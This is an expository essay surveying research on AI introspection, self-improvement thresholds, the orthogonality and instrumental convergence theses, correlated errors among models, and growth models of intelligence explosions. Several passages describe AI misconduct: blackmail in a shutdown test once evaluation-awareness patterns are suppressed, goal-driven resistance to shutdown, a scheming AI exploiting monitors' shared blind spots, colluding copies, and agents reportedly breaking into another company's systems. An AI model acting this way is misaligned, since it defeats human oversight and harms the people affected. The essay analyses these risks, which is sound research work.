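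Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they calculated which pattern of internal activity makes the model more likely, on average across a thousand texts, to say that word now or later. They call the collection of these patterns the J-space, which accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's internal activity.

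In one experiment, researchers asked a language model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The pattern for "spider" appeared partway through the model's processing, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, describes a similar swap of "France" for "China". The model then gave China's capital, language, continent and currency when asked for France's. Because one edit changed all four answers, four different computations must have been using the same pattern.

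The researchers then suppressed the most active contents of the J-space. The model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. But under heavy suppression, its accuracy on two-step reasoning fell from almost perfect to near zero, and its summaries became worse than those of a smaller model. Its performance on mathematical word problems fell much less if it could write out its steps, presumably because the written text took the place of the workspace.

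Something that works like conscious access therefore adds a great deal of ability. It is harder to say whether experience adds any, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on how access and experience are related. Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, hold in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) that being conscious of something is just having it in the workspace. In the same collection, Butlin and colleagues say they remain very uncertain whether language models have experience. They also think it is unproven that the accessible patterns form a single workspace, since the patterns might have little in common beyond being useful.

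Neither view supports the omnipotence assumption. If Dehaene and Naccache are right, a model released in 2025 already had many of the ingredients of consciousness, but it was a useful assistant that later models soon surpassed. If experience is more than access, then access explains the improved reasoning in these experiments, and experience has no obvious role. The workspace also exists before developers train a model to act as an assistant with a character of its own, so it doesn't depend on the model having a stable identity.

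### Can models report their own states?

Self-knowledge is easier to test than experience, but what a model says about itself is poor evidence of it. Models learn from text in which people describe their thoughts, so they can produce convincing descriptions of their own thinking without any self-knowledge. Dehaene and Naccache cite earlier work by Anthropic in which a model could add two numbers, but its account of how it did so had little to do with the method it actually used.

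In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, got round this problem by planting a known state inside the model and asking about it. He recorded the model's internal activity as it prepared to talk about a word such as "dust", then subtracted its average activity for other words to get a pattern for that concept. He told the model that he might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activity, and asked whether it noticed one. The model succeeded only if it said yes and named the concept. It also had to report the injection before mentioning the word, because otherwise it could have worked out the answer by reading its own output.

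Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 percent of trials when Lindsey used the injection strength and layer (stage of processing) that worked best. It made no false reports in 100 trials without an injection. To check whether the injections just made the model more likely to say yes, he also tried them with unrelated questions whose answer was no, and the model did not say yes more often.

The ability was fragile. After Lindsey injected "ocean", the model once denied noticing any thought and then remarked that the ocean was calm. Stronger injections could leave it absorbed in the concept and unable to answer the question. When he asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injected concept.

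In a similar test by Gurnee and colleagues, the model named the right concept in most trials. However, the researchers began its answer with a claim to have detected a thought, so the model only had to name the thought. Their result is therefore not comparable with Lindsey's 20 percent. The prompt in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) asks the model both whether there is a thought and what it is about, and states that half the trials contain none.

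Other researchers have asked whether a model has better information about itself than an outsider does. Zhang and colleagues review two studies from 2025 with conflicting answers. In one, by Binder and colleagues, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on examples of that behaviour. In the other, Song and colleagues tested 21 models on their knowledge of language and found no such advantage.

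Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the two most capable models in Lindsey's experiments, did best overall. Among the others, success at detecting injected thoughts did not closely follow capability. Lindsey suggests that general improvements in intelligence help introspection, whereas in the popular story self-awareness increases intelligence. These models are now old and current ones may well do better, but a higher success rate would not by itself show that introspection had made them more capable.

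### The introspection threshold

Zhang and colleagues argue that a system must be able to represent itself to keep improving itself without help. They begin with a puzzle that the mathematician John von Neumann studied in the late 1940s. Machines usually make things simpler than themselves, yet living things have offspring as complex as they are. Von Neumann concluded that above some critical level of complexity, a machine could build others at least as complex as itself.

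A machine that builds copies of itself needs a blueprint of itself, but the blueprint can't contain a complete copy of itself, because that copy would have to contain another, and so on forever. Von Neumann solved this by using the blueprint twice. The machine follows it to build a new body and copies it without interpreting it, so that the new machine has a blueprint too.

A computer program can reconstruct its own code in the same way. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that, for any computable way of transforming programs, some program behaves exactly like its own transformed version. Zhang and colleagues apply the theorem to a transformation with three stages:

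e′ = M(V(f(e)))

Here e is the program's code. The simulator f runs that code for a limited number of steps, V evaluates the result, and M uses the evaluation to rewrite the code. The new program e′ then does the same to itself. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that AI systems with enough of this capacity for introspection can keep improving themselves, while those with too little will stall or deteriorate when they try.

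They prove three things about this formal model. First, a program of this kind can reach any possible code through a finite series of edits, including edits to the part that does the editing. Second, and conversely, a system that can work out and make any edit to any part of itself, without receiving its code from outside, needs a complete description of itself. The proof considers an edit that changes nothing, which requires the system to output its entire code, so it must in effect already have a complete description. Third, no general procedure can decide whether a rewritten program is better than the old one.

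The proof of the first result has the program try every possible string of symbols, starting with the shortest, until it reaches the right one. There are more strings of 300 bits than atoms in the observable universe. The theorem therefore doesn't show how fast a system could improve, and Zhang and colleagues accept that their results do not guarantee any improvement.

The second result matters less for takeoff than it first appears, because it assumes that nobody gives the system its code. In a laboratory, a model with permission can open the files that contain its training code. Zhang and colleagues agree that such a system needs no internal self-description but regard it as still dependent on outside help. That is true, but a laboratory could keep providing the files throughout an intelligence explosion. A system could also improve a great deal without being able to rewrite every part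 of itself.

The paper reports no new experiments, but Zhang and colleagues conclude from earlier ones that present models have only fragmentary self-knowledge. One obstacle is that a model has far too many weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, to read them all at once. The paper leaves open whether the threshold is sharp or gradual, and its argument doesn't depend on whether the system has experiences.

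### A system that edits its own training code

Self-knowledge could help an AI system choose which improvements to test first. Suppose a system maintains the code that trains its successor and makes too many programming errors. Ten changes to the code might fix the main cause, but only one will, and each takes two days to test. If the system has no idea which to try first, it needs 5.5 tests on average, or 11 days.

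Now suppose the system keeps a log of its mistakes, and most of them occur in long programs, after the system loses track of something it wrote earlier. This suggests testing two of the ten changes first. If the diagnosis is right, the system needs an average of 1.5 tests, or three days, before it can train its successor and begin the next round.

If the diagnosis is wrong, the system wastes two tests before working through the other eight changes, and the average rises to 13 days, so a system with false self-knowledge takes longer than one with none. If the diagnosis is right with probability p, the average time is 13 − 10p days. A system that is right half the time averages eight days, and one that is right 80 percent of the time averages five. Each additional ten percentage points of accuracy saves one day, and progress never suddenly speeds up. Even a system that knew exactly which change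 to make would need two days to test it.

Nothing in this example requires subjective experience. The log could be a spreadsheet, and a human engineer could reach the same diagnosis from it. Frustration at its mistakes would help the system only if it led to better choices about what to test.

### Why no sudden awakening follows

Self-knowledge is therefore the kind of self-awareness that could matter to takeoff, because it can shorten each round of improvement. It could also make a system harder to control, since a model that can recognise a test may behave well only because it is being tested. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant and learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. The model never blackmailed him, but its internal patterns for "fake" and "fictional" were active as it read the emails. When the researchers switched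 off patterns like these, it sometimes threatened blackmail.

Self-knowledge can develop piece by piece. Lindsey found that Opus 4.1 relied on different layers to detect injected thoughts and to recognise words that someone else had put into its answer. A system may know a lot about its programming errors but nothing about how it does addition. Developers can also give it much of this information in logs, test results and source files, so it doesn't have to discover it on its own.

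Zhang and colleagues' threshold is the closest thing in this research to an awakening. In their formal model, a program either has a complete description of itself or lacks one, and it has to cross that threshold only once. But a program that had just crossed it would still have the same computers, would still have to wait for the same experiments, and would have no general way to tell which of its possible successors was better.

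## Whether AI minds would be alike or as varied as human minds

In the popular story, self-awareness gives a machine a particular character as well as greater ability. The machine in films is nearly always cold and determined to rule. If self-awareness had that effect, all self-aware AIs would want the same thing, and anyone who knew that an AI was self-aware could predict what it wanted.

AIs could instead differ from one another about as much as people do, with some ambitious and others timid. They could differ far more than people, since nobody has to give a machine any human traits. Or they could turn out much alike without being power-hungry, because their developers use similar data and methods. The claims of great variety and of likeness could both be right, because the case for variety is mostly about which minds are possible, while the evidence of likeness comes from models that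 companies have built.

### The space of possible minds

In 1984 the computer scientist Aaron Sloman published the paper "The structure of the space of possible minds". As Ball (2022) recounts in *The Book of Minds*, Sloman began with familiar differences, such as those between adults and infants, between cultures, and between people, chimpanzees and mice. He noted that machines differ too, even those from the same production line, because identical computers behave differently when running different programs.

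Sloman wanted researchers to stop looking for one boundary between things with minds and things without. He proposed to describe each kind of mind by what it can and can't do, such as recognising a face, solving a problem or appreciating a poem. He expected this work to reveal many sharp divisions and "not two but many extremes". If he was right, a machine could cross some of these divisions and not others, and there would be no single moment when it "woke up" with a complete human-style mind.

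Yudkowsky turned the idea into a warning in 2008. He pictured all human minds as a tiny dot inside a huge sphere of possible minds. People can't differ much, because they belong to one sexually reproducing species and their brains have the same basic design. AI designs have no similar constraint, and he wrote that two of them might be less alike than a person and a petunia, which share some molecular machinery.

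He also argued from the number of possible minds. Roughly 2 to the power of a trillion minds could be specified in a trillion bits or less, so a claim about what all minds do has that many chances to be false. Both "every self-aware machine would want to rule" and "no machine would ever want to rule" are claims of this kind.

The counting argument shows that such claims are rash, but it can't be used to predict what engineers will build. Libraries contain very little gibberish, even though nearly every possible book is gibberish. A commenter on the forum post MinibearRex (2012), *[SEQ RERUN] The Design Space of Minds in General* similarly distinguishes all possible AIs from those that people could invent in the near future. The second group is far smaller, and its members may have a lot in common.

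The AI researcher Murray Shanahan took up Sloman's phrase and in 2016 sketched the space along two axes, human-likeness and capacity for consciousness, with people high on both. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (Shanahan, 2024), he uses "conscious exotica" for beings that are conscious but extremely unlike any animal on Earth. If such beings are possible, we could not tell whether an AI has human ambitions just from knowing that it is conscious.

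Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, suggests that aspects of consciousness that occur together in people could exist separately in a machine. An AI might be aware of its surroundings but have no emotions or capacity to suffer. It would then lack the resentment that drives many fictional machines, although it might still do harm for other reasons.

### Any goal with any level of intelligence

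In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses the political philosopher Hannah Arendt and the television comedian Benny Hill to illustrate how narrow the range of human minds is. Their personalities seem vastly different to us, but an expert might be unable to tell their brains apart, and their minds are very similar compared with the full range of possible minds.

Bostrom's main claim is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. A superintelligence might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or about calculating digits of pi.

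Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so a being could be highly intelligent without seeing that counting sand is pointless. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. He could be brilliant at arranging his life to satisfy this preference, even if it is irrational. Similarly, even if some moral truths would motivate anyone who fully understood them, a machine could plan superbly without understanding them.

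This reply succeeds partly because of how Bostrom defines intelligence. Somebody could still hope that the skills a machine needs for planning will in practice bring moral understanding with them, since the thesis only says which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. Bostrom also allows exceptions. A very simple mind may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

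If the orthogonality thesis is right, high intelligence doesn't guarantee that a machine will want to rule, or that it will be wise and kind. Bostrom suggests predicting what a particular AI will want from what its designers intended, if they were competent enough to achieve it. An AI copied from a human brain might inherit that person's motives. Language models fall between these cases, because developers train them on human writing and then adjust their behaviour.

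### Different goals, similar plans

Part of the film plot could still happen even if this argument is right. Bostrom also proposes the instrumental convergence thesis, that agents with very different final goals would often pursue the same intermediate ones, because some things are useful for almost any purpose. An AI that cares only about calculating digits of pi can calculate more with more computers, so it has a reason to acquire them and the energy to run them. It will calculate fewer if somebody switches it off or changes its goal, so it has a reason to prevent both. If people might interfere, it has a reason to remove them.

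Such an AI would seek power without enjoying it. Bostrom compares this to filing a tax return, which people with all sorts of aims find useful, though nobody would say they have a drive to file one.

Even a modest goal might lead an AI to acquire resources endlessly. Bostrom imagines an AI that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check the count again and again. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the AI continues if it has nothing better to do and loses nothing by using more resources.

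That example depends on an AI that values every tiny increase in certainty. An AI that was satisfied with being 99 percent sure would soon stop taking the world's metal. Gaining resources or intelligence also has to be worth the effort. For intelligence, Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

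The argument is weaker still if the AI has rivals. An AI that faces others of similar power may find that it would lose more than it gained by expanding, or that they have already taken what it wants. Bostrom admits that competition between superintelligences complicates his reasoning in ways nobody fully understands. His argument is therefore most convincing for an AI that already has no serious opposition. It better explains what such an AI might do than how it would reach that position.

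### How similar today's models are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested whether different language models have different ideas. They gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests of the kind people send to chatbots, and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They used a program to convert each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then scored how similar any two answers were, with 1 as the closest possible match.

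When a model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Answers from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and from OpenAI both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of phone cases.

The models do give similar answers, but these scores make them look more alike than they are, because much of the high score comes from answering the same request. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the original work's comparison figure, about 0.1, came from answers to unrelated requests. Two answers to the same request will share a topic and a format whoever writes them. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore picked out pairs that answered the same request with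 different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20 and 32 percent of those pairs still scored above 0.8. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 61 percent of all same-request pairs scored above 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety.

Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 more recent models for metaphors about time, and 80.5 percent of the 750 answers compared it to a river. This result alone doesn't show that the models are more alike than people, who have compared time to a river since ancient Greece. Nobody knows how many people would do so if asked today. The researchers ran a small pilot to find out, but suspected that language models had written most of the "human" answers.

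*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Wenger and Kenett which found that models' answers on creative tasks were much more alike than people's. This suggests that current models vary less than people do, at least when they write creatively without special instructions.

When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the answers became more varied by most of their measures. Among answers the researchers could classify, the share using the most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent. But the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, so some of the added variety may have been in wording.

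None of this shows whether two models have similar goals, since people who use the same cliché about time can want entirely different things from life.

### Shared mistakes

Kim and colleagues measured how alike models are by looking at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because good models will agree on correct answers anyway. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same option 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. In another dataset, with 349 models, the figure was 42 percent, compared with about 13 percent by chance.

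Models from the same company tended to make more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend and warns that models' mistakes are becoming more alike while also becoming harder for people to spot.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three leading models from rival companies: OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5. Each had to choose the better of two responses, for 400 pairs of responses. On average they chose correctly 92 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, where 0 would mean that they erred independently and 1 that they always erred together. The researchers converted this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

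effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For these three models, which came from competing companies, the result is 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4, so together they gave little more independent evidence than one model would.

Larger panels of models also make correlated errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of roughly 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, but the best single model reached 90.5 percent. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4 percent of the questions, but the wrong models often outvoted the correct ones.

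Faulty answer keys could account for some of these shared errors. If the key is wrong, good models will all disagree with it, and researchers will count their disagreement as a shared error. That would affect the most accurate models most, since they make few other errors. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how difficult weaker models found each pair, and the correlation barely changed, but such an adjustment might not detect a wrong key.

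Forecasting avoids this difficulty because each forecast can be checked against what happened. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions with known outcomes and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. But a surprising event makes almost every forecaster wrong in the same direction, so some of that correlation would appear among people too.

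Current AI models are probably alike partly because they are trained on overlapping text, get similar feedback from human raters and have similar designs. These conditions could change, but for now the range of minds that companies build looks much narrower than the range that Sloman and Yudkowsky described.

### How stable a model's character is

A single model may also behave like several different characters. Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić (2024), in *Personality testing of large language models*, gave personality questionnaires to seven models, including GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3, and repeated them a short time later. Llama 3 and GPT-4o gave fairly consistent answers, while GPT-4 and Gemini were less consistent, and the results also depended on the trait measured. Where the answers were consistent enough to interpret, they mostly described an agreeable and conscientious character with little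 tendency to manipulate others.

That is roughly the opposite of the film villain, but the models are now old, and the questionnaires record only how a model describes itself. Developers also train models to make a good impression. Bodroža and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers bypassed GPT-4's safety training. Its answers then became more like an average person's in most respects, but it scored higher on psychopathy than people or any other model tested.

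Shanahan argues that a language model plays a role, and that this role can change because it isn't fixed when a conversation begins. At each point, several characters are consistent with what the model has written so far, and which one continues depends partly on chance. A user can return to an earlier point and get a different character. On this account, a model that talks about wanting to survive is playing a character who wants to survive, and has no such desire of its own.

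This offers some reassurance about what the model wants, but less about what it might do. Shanahan notes that a model with access to tools can send real emails and make real purchases while role-playing. A model playing a power-hungry machine could therefore cause real damage, even if it would have played a helpful clerk after a slightly different prompt.

### Many AIs or one

If AIs differ, they might prevent any one of them from becoming all-powerful. An AI that tried to seize control would face others that wanted something else and were clever enough to notice the attempt. This would require several AIs of similar strength that can notice what the others miss. AIs are more likely to be similar in strength if, as Hanson expects, progress spreads among many developers.

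The shared errors make that harder. Suppose two models check every decision and a person investigates whenever they disagree, so a mistake gets through only if both models make it. If their error rates are p and q, the chance of this is

pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

With Hossain and colleagues' figures for two leading models, a mistake would get through on about 4.8 percent of decisions, compared with 0.6 percent if the models' errors were independent. The open-weight models in the study, which anyone can download, were right only 66 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of just 0.07 with those of leading models. Pairing one of them with a leading model would let a mistake through on about 3.6 percent of decisions. The weaker model would be the better second checker because its errors overlap less with the leading model's, but the person would have to settle about a third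 of all decisions instead of one in fifteen.

An AI that is hiding a plan is harder to monitor than one that makes honest mistakes. If its monitors are AI models with the same blind spots, it could learn what they are likely to miss by studying its own failures.

AIs with different goals might also bargain rather than fight. Bostrom suggests that agents able to verifiably change their own goals could use this ability to enforce deals. Two AIs might then divide the world's resources between them and leave people out. The European empires of the nineteenth century limited one another's power, but that did little for the people they colonised. So variety would protect us only if some of the powerful AIs were also working on our behalf.

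The opposite argument is that AI minds could be alike because a company can run many copies of one model. If that model has a dangerous goal, every copy may have it. The copies would not need to persuade one another to pursue it, and a copy assigned to watch the others might side with them.

Copies of an AI with the same goal don't always want the same outcome. If each wants as many digits of pi as possible to be calculated, it doesn't matter to them which copy does it, but if each wants to keep itself running, they are rivals for the same computers. Bostrom thinks software agents may care little about the survival of a particular copy, which would make cooperation easier.

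The copies would also have to stay alike while doing different jobs under different instructions, and Shanahan's account of role-play suggests this is far from certain. They would need to coordinate without people noticing, either by exchanging messages or by each predicting what the others would do. Something close to this has already happened on a small scale. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, and METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined in.

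Being alike would also be a weakness. A trick that fooled or disabled one copy would probably work on the rest, so people who discovered it could use it against all of them at once.

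## When self-improvement speeds up and when it fades

Many technologies help to improve themselves without setting off runaway growth. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that better computer chips run better tools for designing chips. Such a loop speeds up only if each improvement adds more to the research effort than to the difficulty of the next improvement. Bostrom's ratio of optimisation power to recalcitrance expresses the same idea, and economists have a version whose quantities researchers can try to measure.

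### The growth model

The economist Charles Jones published the basic model in 1995 to explain how technology grows in general. Applied to AI, it relates two quantities. Software efficiency, S, is the amount of work that AI software gets out of a given amount of computing power. Research input, R, is the effort that goes into improving the software. Leaving out a constant that sets the units, the model is

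growth rate of S = S^(−β) × R^λ

The exponent β reflects how much harder improvements become to find as the software gets better. If β is 0.5 and S has risen fourfold, the same research effort makes S grow half as fast as before. Thorstad's fishing pond, where the easy fish are caught first, illustrates a high β. AI researchers have already found some of the easy improvements. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) mentions removing duplicated text from training data and better balancing a model's size with the amount of data it learns from.

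The exponent λ reflects how much additional researchers contribute when they work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make S grow twice as fast. The exponent is lower when researchers partly duplicate one another's work, as Lambert expects large numbers of AI agents to do.

When a constant number of people do the research, growth slows as S rises. Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of computers. Whenever S doubles, the same computers do twice as much research, so R rises in proportion to S. Replacing R with S gives

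growth rate of S = S^(λ − β)

If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves. If they are equal, S grows exponentially at a constant rate. If λ is smaller, S keeps rising, but each doubling takes longer than the last. The outcome depends on whether the ratio r = λ/β, known as the returns to research, is above or below 1.

Researchers can estimate r from years when people did the research, because r is also the number of times S doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. If r is 2, doubling all the research ever done makes the software four times as efficient. Once AI does the research, this efficiency gain provides four times the research effort, which is more than the next doubling requires.

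### Ten doublings

Self-improvement can accelerate without causing overnight change. If the first doubling of S takes six months and β is 0.5, each later doubling takes 2^(−0.5(r − 1)) times as long as the one before it.

| r | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 11 months | 84 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 60 months |
| 1.2 | 3 months | 45 months |
| 2 | 8 days | 20 months |

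Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. At r = 1.2, each doubling is faster than the last, but all ten still take almost four years. At r = 2, the first four doublings take more than 15 months and the other six take less than five months.

The pace also depends on how long the first doubling takes. If full automation cut it to one month, all these times would shrink to a sixth. Even at r = 0.8, where self-improvement fades, ten doublings would then take only 14 months and could still change AI enormously.

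Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that models of this kind describe an explosion of efficiency, or of labour, because a rise in S lets the same computers run more AI researchers of the same quality. Software that is a thousand times as efficient isn't a thousand times as intelligent. Ord considers the result something of a lower bound, since the AI could also use its research to become more intelligent.

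### Estimates of r

Researchers have estimated r by comparing how fast software improved in a field with how fast research input grew. Tadepalli collects several of these estimates. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) compared several fields. Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025) used data on computer vision, and Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024) studied computer chess. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025), writing for Epoch AI, looked at both language models and computer vision.

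| Estimate | Data | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | not given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |

Most of the central values are above 1, and the highest is for language models, the most relevant field. But three of the five ranges include values on both sides of 1, so the data do not show whether fully automated research would accelerate or fade.

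These estimates may also be too high for a laboratory with a fixed number of computers, because computing power grew rapidly during the years they cover, and some new methods help only when developers train much larger models. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested this by retraining old model designs with and without certain innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. That leaves a gain of about 2.6-fold in eleven years, or 9 percent a year. Staff at leading laboratories have recently more than doubled each year, so if only that 9 percent counted, r would be about 0.1.

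That figure is probably too pessimistic. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers may have found methods suited to large scale because they were constantly adding computers. If the supply of computers stopped growing, they would have reason to look for methods that don't need more. Nobody knows how many such methods there are.

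### While people still do part of the research

The ratio r describes what would happen after AI had taken over all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop could already sustain itself while people still do part of the work. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which places models' results from many benchmarks on a common scale. By their estimates, r is about 1, and doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. The loop then sustains itself only if those 4.5 points also double the research effort, an increase of roughly 15 percent per point.

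The recent figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. Even a fourfold gain would be only 9 percent per point, compounded.

However, 9 percent is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful to researchers. If the first eight points had made staff a third more productive and the last eight had tripled their productivity, the total increase would still be fourfold, but each of the last eight points would have added nearly 15 percent. Cunningham and colleagues think the return is rising, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

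Cunningham and colleagues also describe how an acceleration could begin and then stall. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that process need almost no computing power, training would become only about twice as efficient, and then progress would stop until somebody improved the other process. They expect such spurts because AI will probably help most where results are easy to check. For the same reason, AI might become extraordinarily good at optimising algorithms but improve much less at the work most of the economy needs, which is harder to check.

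### How long each round takes

The growth model treats improvement as continuous, but a laboratory has to design, train and test a new system before that system can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of one such round the generation time, and he shows that it decides whether growth can become infinite by a definite date, as it does in the growth model whenever r is above 1. In the example with r = 2, S would become infinite after about 20 and a half months. (Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, but it rises above 1 at the same point.)

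Suppose every round takes six months, and the first round doubles capability, the second quadruples it, the third multiplies it by eight, and so on. After five years the laboratory has completed ten rounds, and capability has grown by a factor of about 36 quadrillion. It is still finite, and will be at every later date. Capability also stays finite if the rounds get shorter but never fall below some minimum length, whether a month or a minute.

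Infinite growth by a definite date requires infinitely many rounds before that date, so the generation time has to approach zero quickly. Rounds lasting one year, half a year, a quarter, an eighth and so on all fit into two years, but rounds lasting one year, a half, a third, a quarter and so on never fit into any fixed period, because their sum grows without limit. Ord calls the requirement that the rounds shrink fast enough the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about endless series of steps. If it is met, adding the same small amount in each round is enough for infinite growth by that date, whereas no gain per round is large enough if it isn't.

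Yudkowsky's 1996 calculation, in which computer speed doubles infinitely many times in four years, meets this condition because each doubling halves the time to the next. Ord traces the idea to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in 1985. But Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. An AI might rewrite the software tools around itself in seconds, but improving the main stage of training takes months, and replacing the machines that print computer chips takes decades. The fastest loops change only a small part of the system, so he expects them to run out of improvements soon.

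Ord therefore describes an intelligence explosion in phases. As AI takes over the research, each round of improvement gets shorter and growth accelerates. Once the rounds can't get much shorter, growth continues at a fast but steady exponential rate. Eventually capability levels off, perhaps because of the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or training data. That level may be far below the best mind that physics allows. He adds that even a perfect reasoner would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", since it would still need experiments to learn about the world.

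Few if any researchers expect infinite capability, so ruling it out doesn't make a fast takeoff much less likely. Ord gives an example in which capability grows by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after. If that pattern continued, capability would never become infinite, but it would rise about 300-fold in the first year. He also warns that a tenfold speed-up, with no further acceleration, would produce a decade of progress every year.

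The generation time also limits finite growth. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, compares how much an improvement adds to research productivity with how much harder it makes further progress. He calls the result a reproduction number, and in the simple growth model it equals r. When it is above 1, small gains lead to larger ones in the next cycle, much as neutrons multiplied in Yudkowsky's reactor. If the number is 1.5 and a development cycle takes six months, the effect of a small gain can double no faster than about every ten months. Adding researchers or computers brings the laboratory closer to that limit, but only a shorter cycle would allow faster doubling.

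Burtsev's number can pass 1 at any level of intelligence, and the acceleration that follows may at first be too slight to notice. Progress can also be very fast while the number is below 1, because a laboratory has many people and computers. A steep rise in test scores is therefore weak evidence that AI is driving its own improvement.

### Capability and efficiency

Tadepalli finds it implausible that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one, as they can in the growth model. He doubts that any number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The same objection applies to copies of an AI that can't do some of the necessary tasks.

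He therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much research AI gets out of each unit of computing power on those tasks. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) had similarly distinguished the share of tasks that AI performs from its productivity at them. Jones listed both, along with the strength of bottlenecks, as the main influences on how much AI speeds up research.

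If people still do a tenth of the work, research can go at most ten times as fast, but only if it needs all its tasks in fixed proportions. Researchers can often make up for less of one kind of work with more of another, such as running extra tests when they lack a good theory. Tadepalli represents this flexibility with a number σ, where 0 means fixed proportions. If α is the share of tasks that AI can do, the greatest possible speed-up is

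1 ÷ (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

With α at 0.9, the maximum speedup is tenfold if σ is 0, but more than 360-fold if σ is 0.61, Tadepalli's central value. So two people who agree about how much work AI can do may disagree widely about how much it could speed up research. Economists have only rough evidence about σ for AI research, and Tadepalli takes his value from a model of the whole economy.

If efficiency improves but capability doesn't improve fast enough, the tasks that only people can do slow everything else down. If capability improves without efficiency, AI can do more kinds of work, but the AI workforce doesn't grow, because the same computers have to do all of it. In Tadepalli's model, acceleration can therefore sustain itself with a fixed number of people and computers only if both returns are above 1, and the lower return determines the pace.

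He combines four estimates of efficiency and concludes that AI has become about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while the research staff at leading laboratories has become about 2.4 times as large each year. Comparing these growth rates gives a return of 1.07, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

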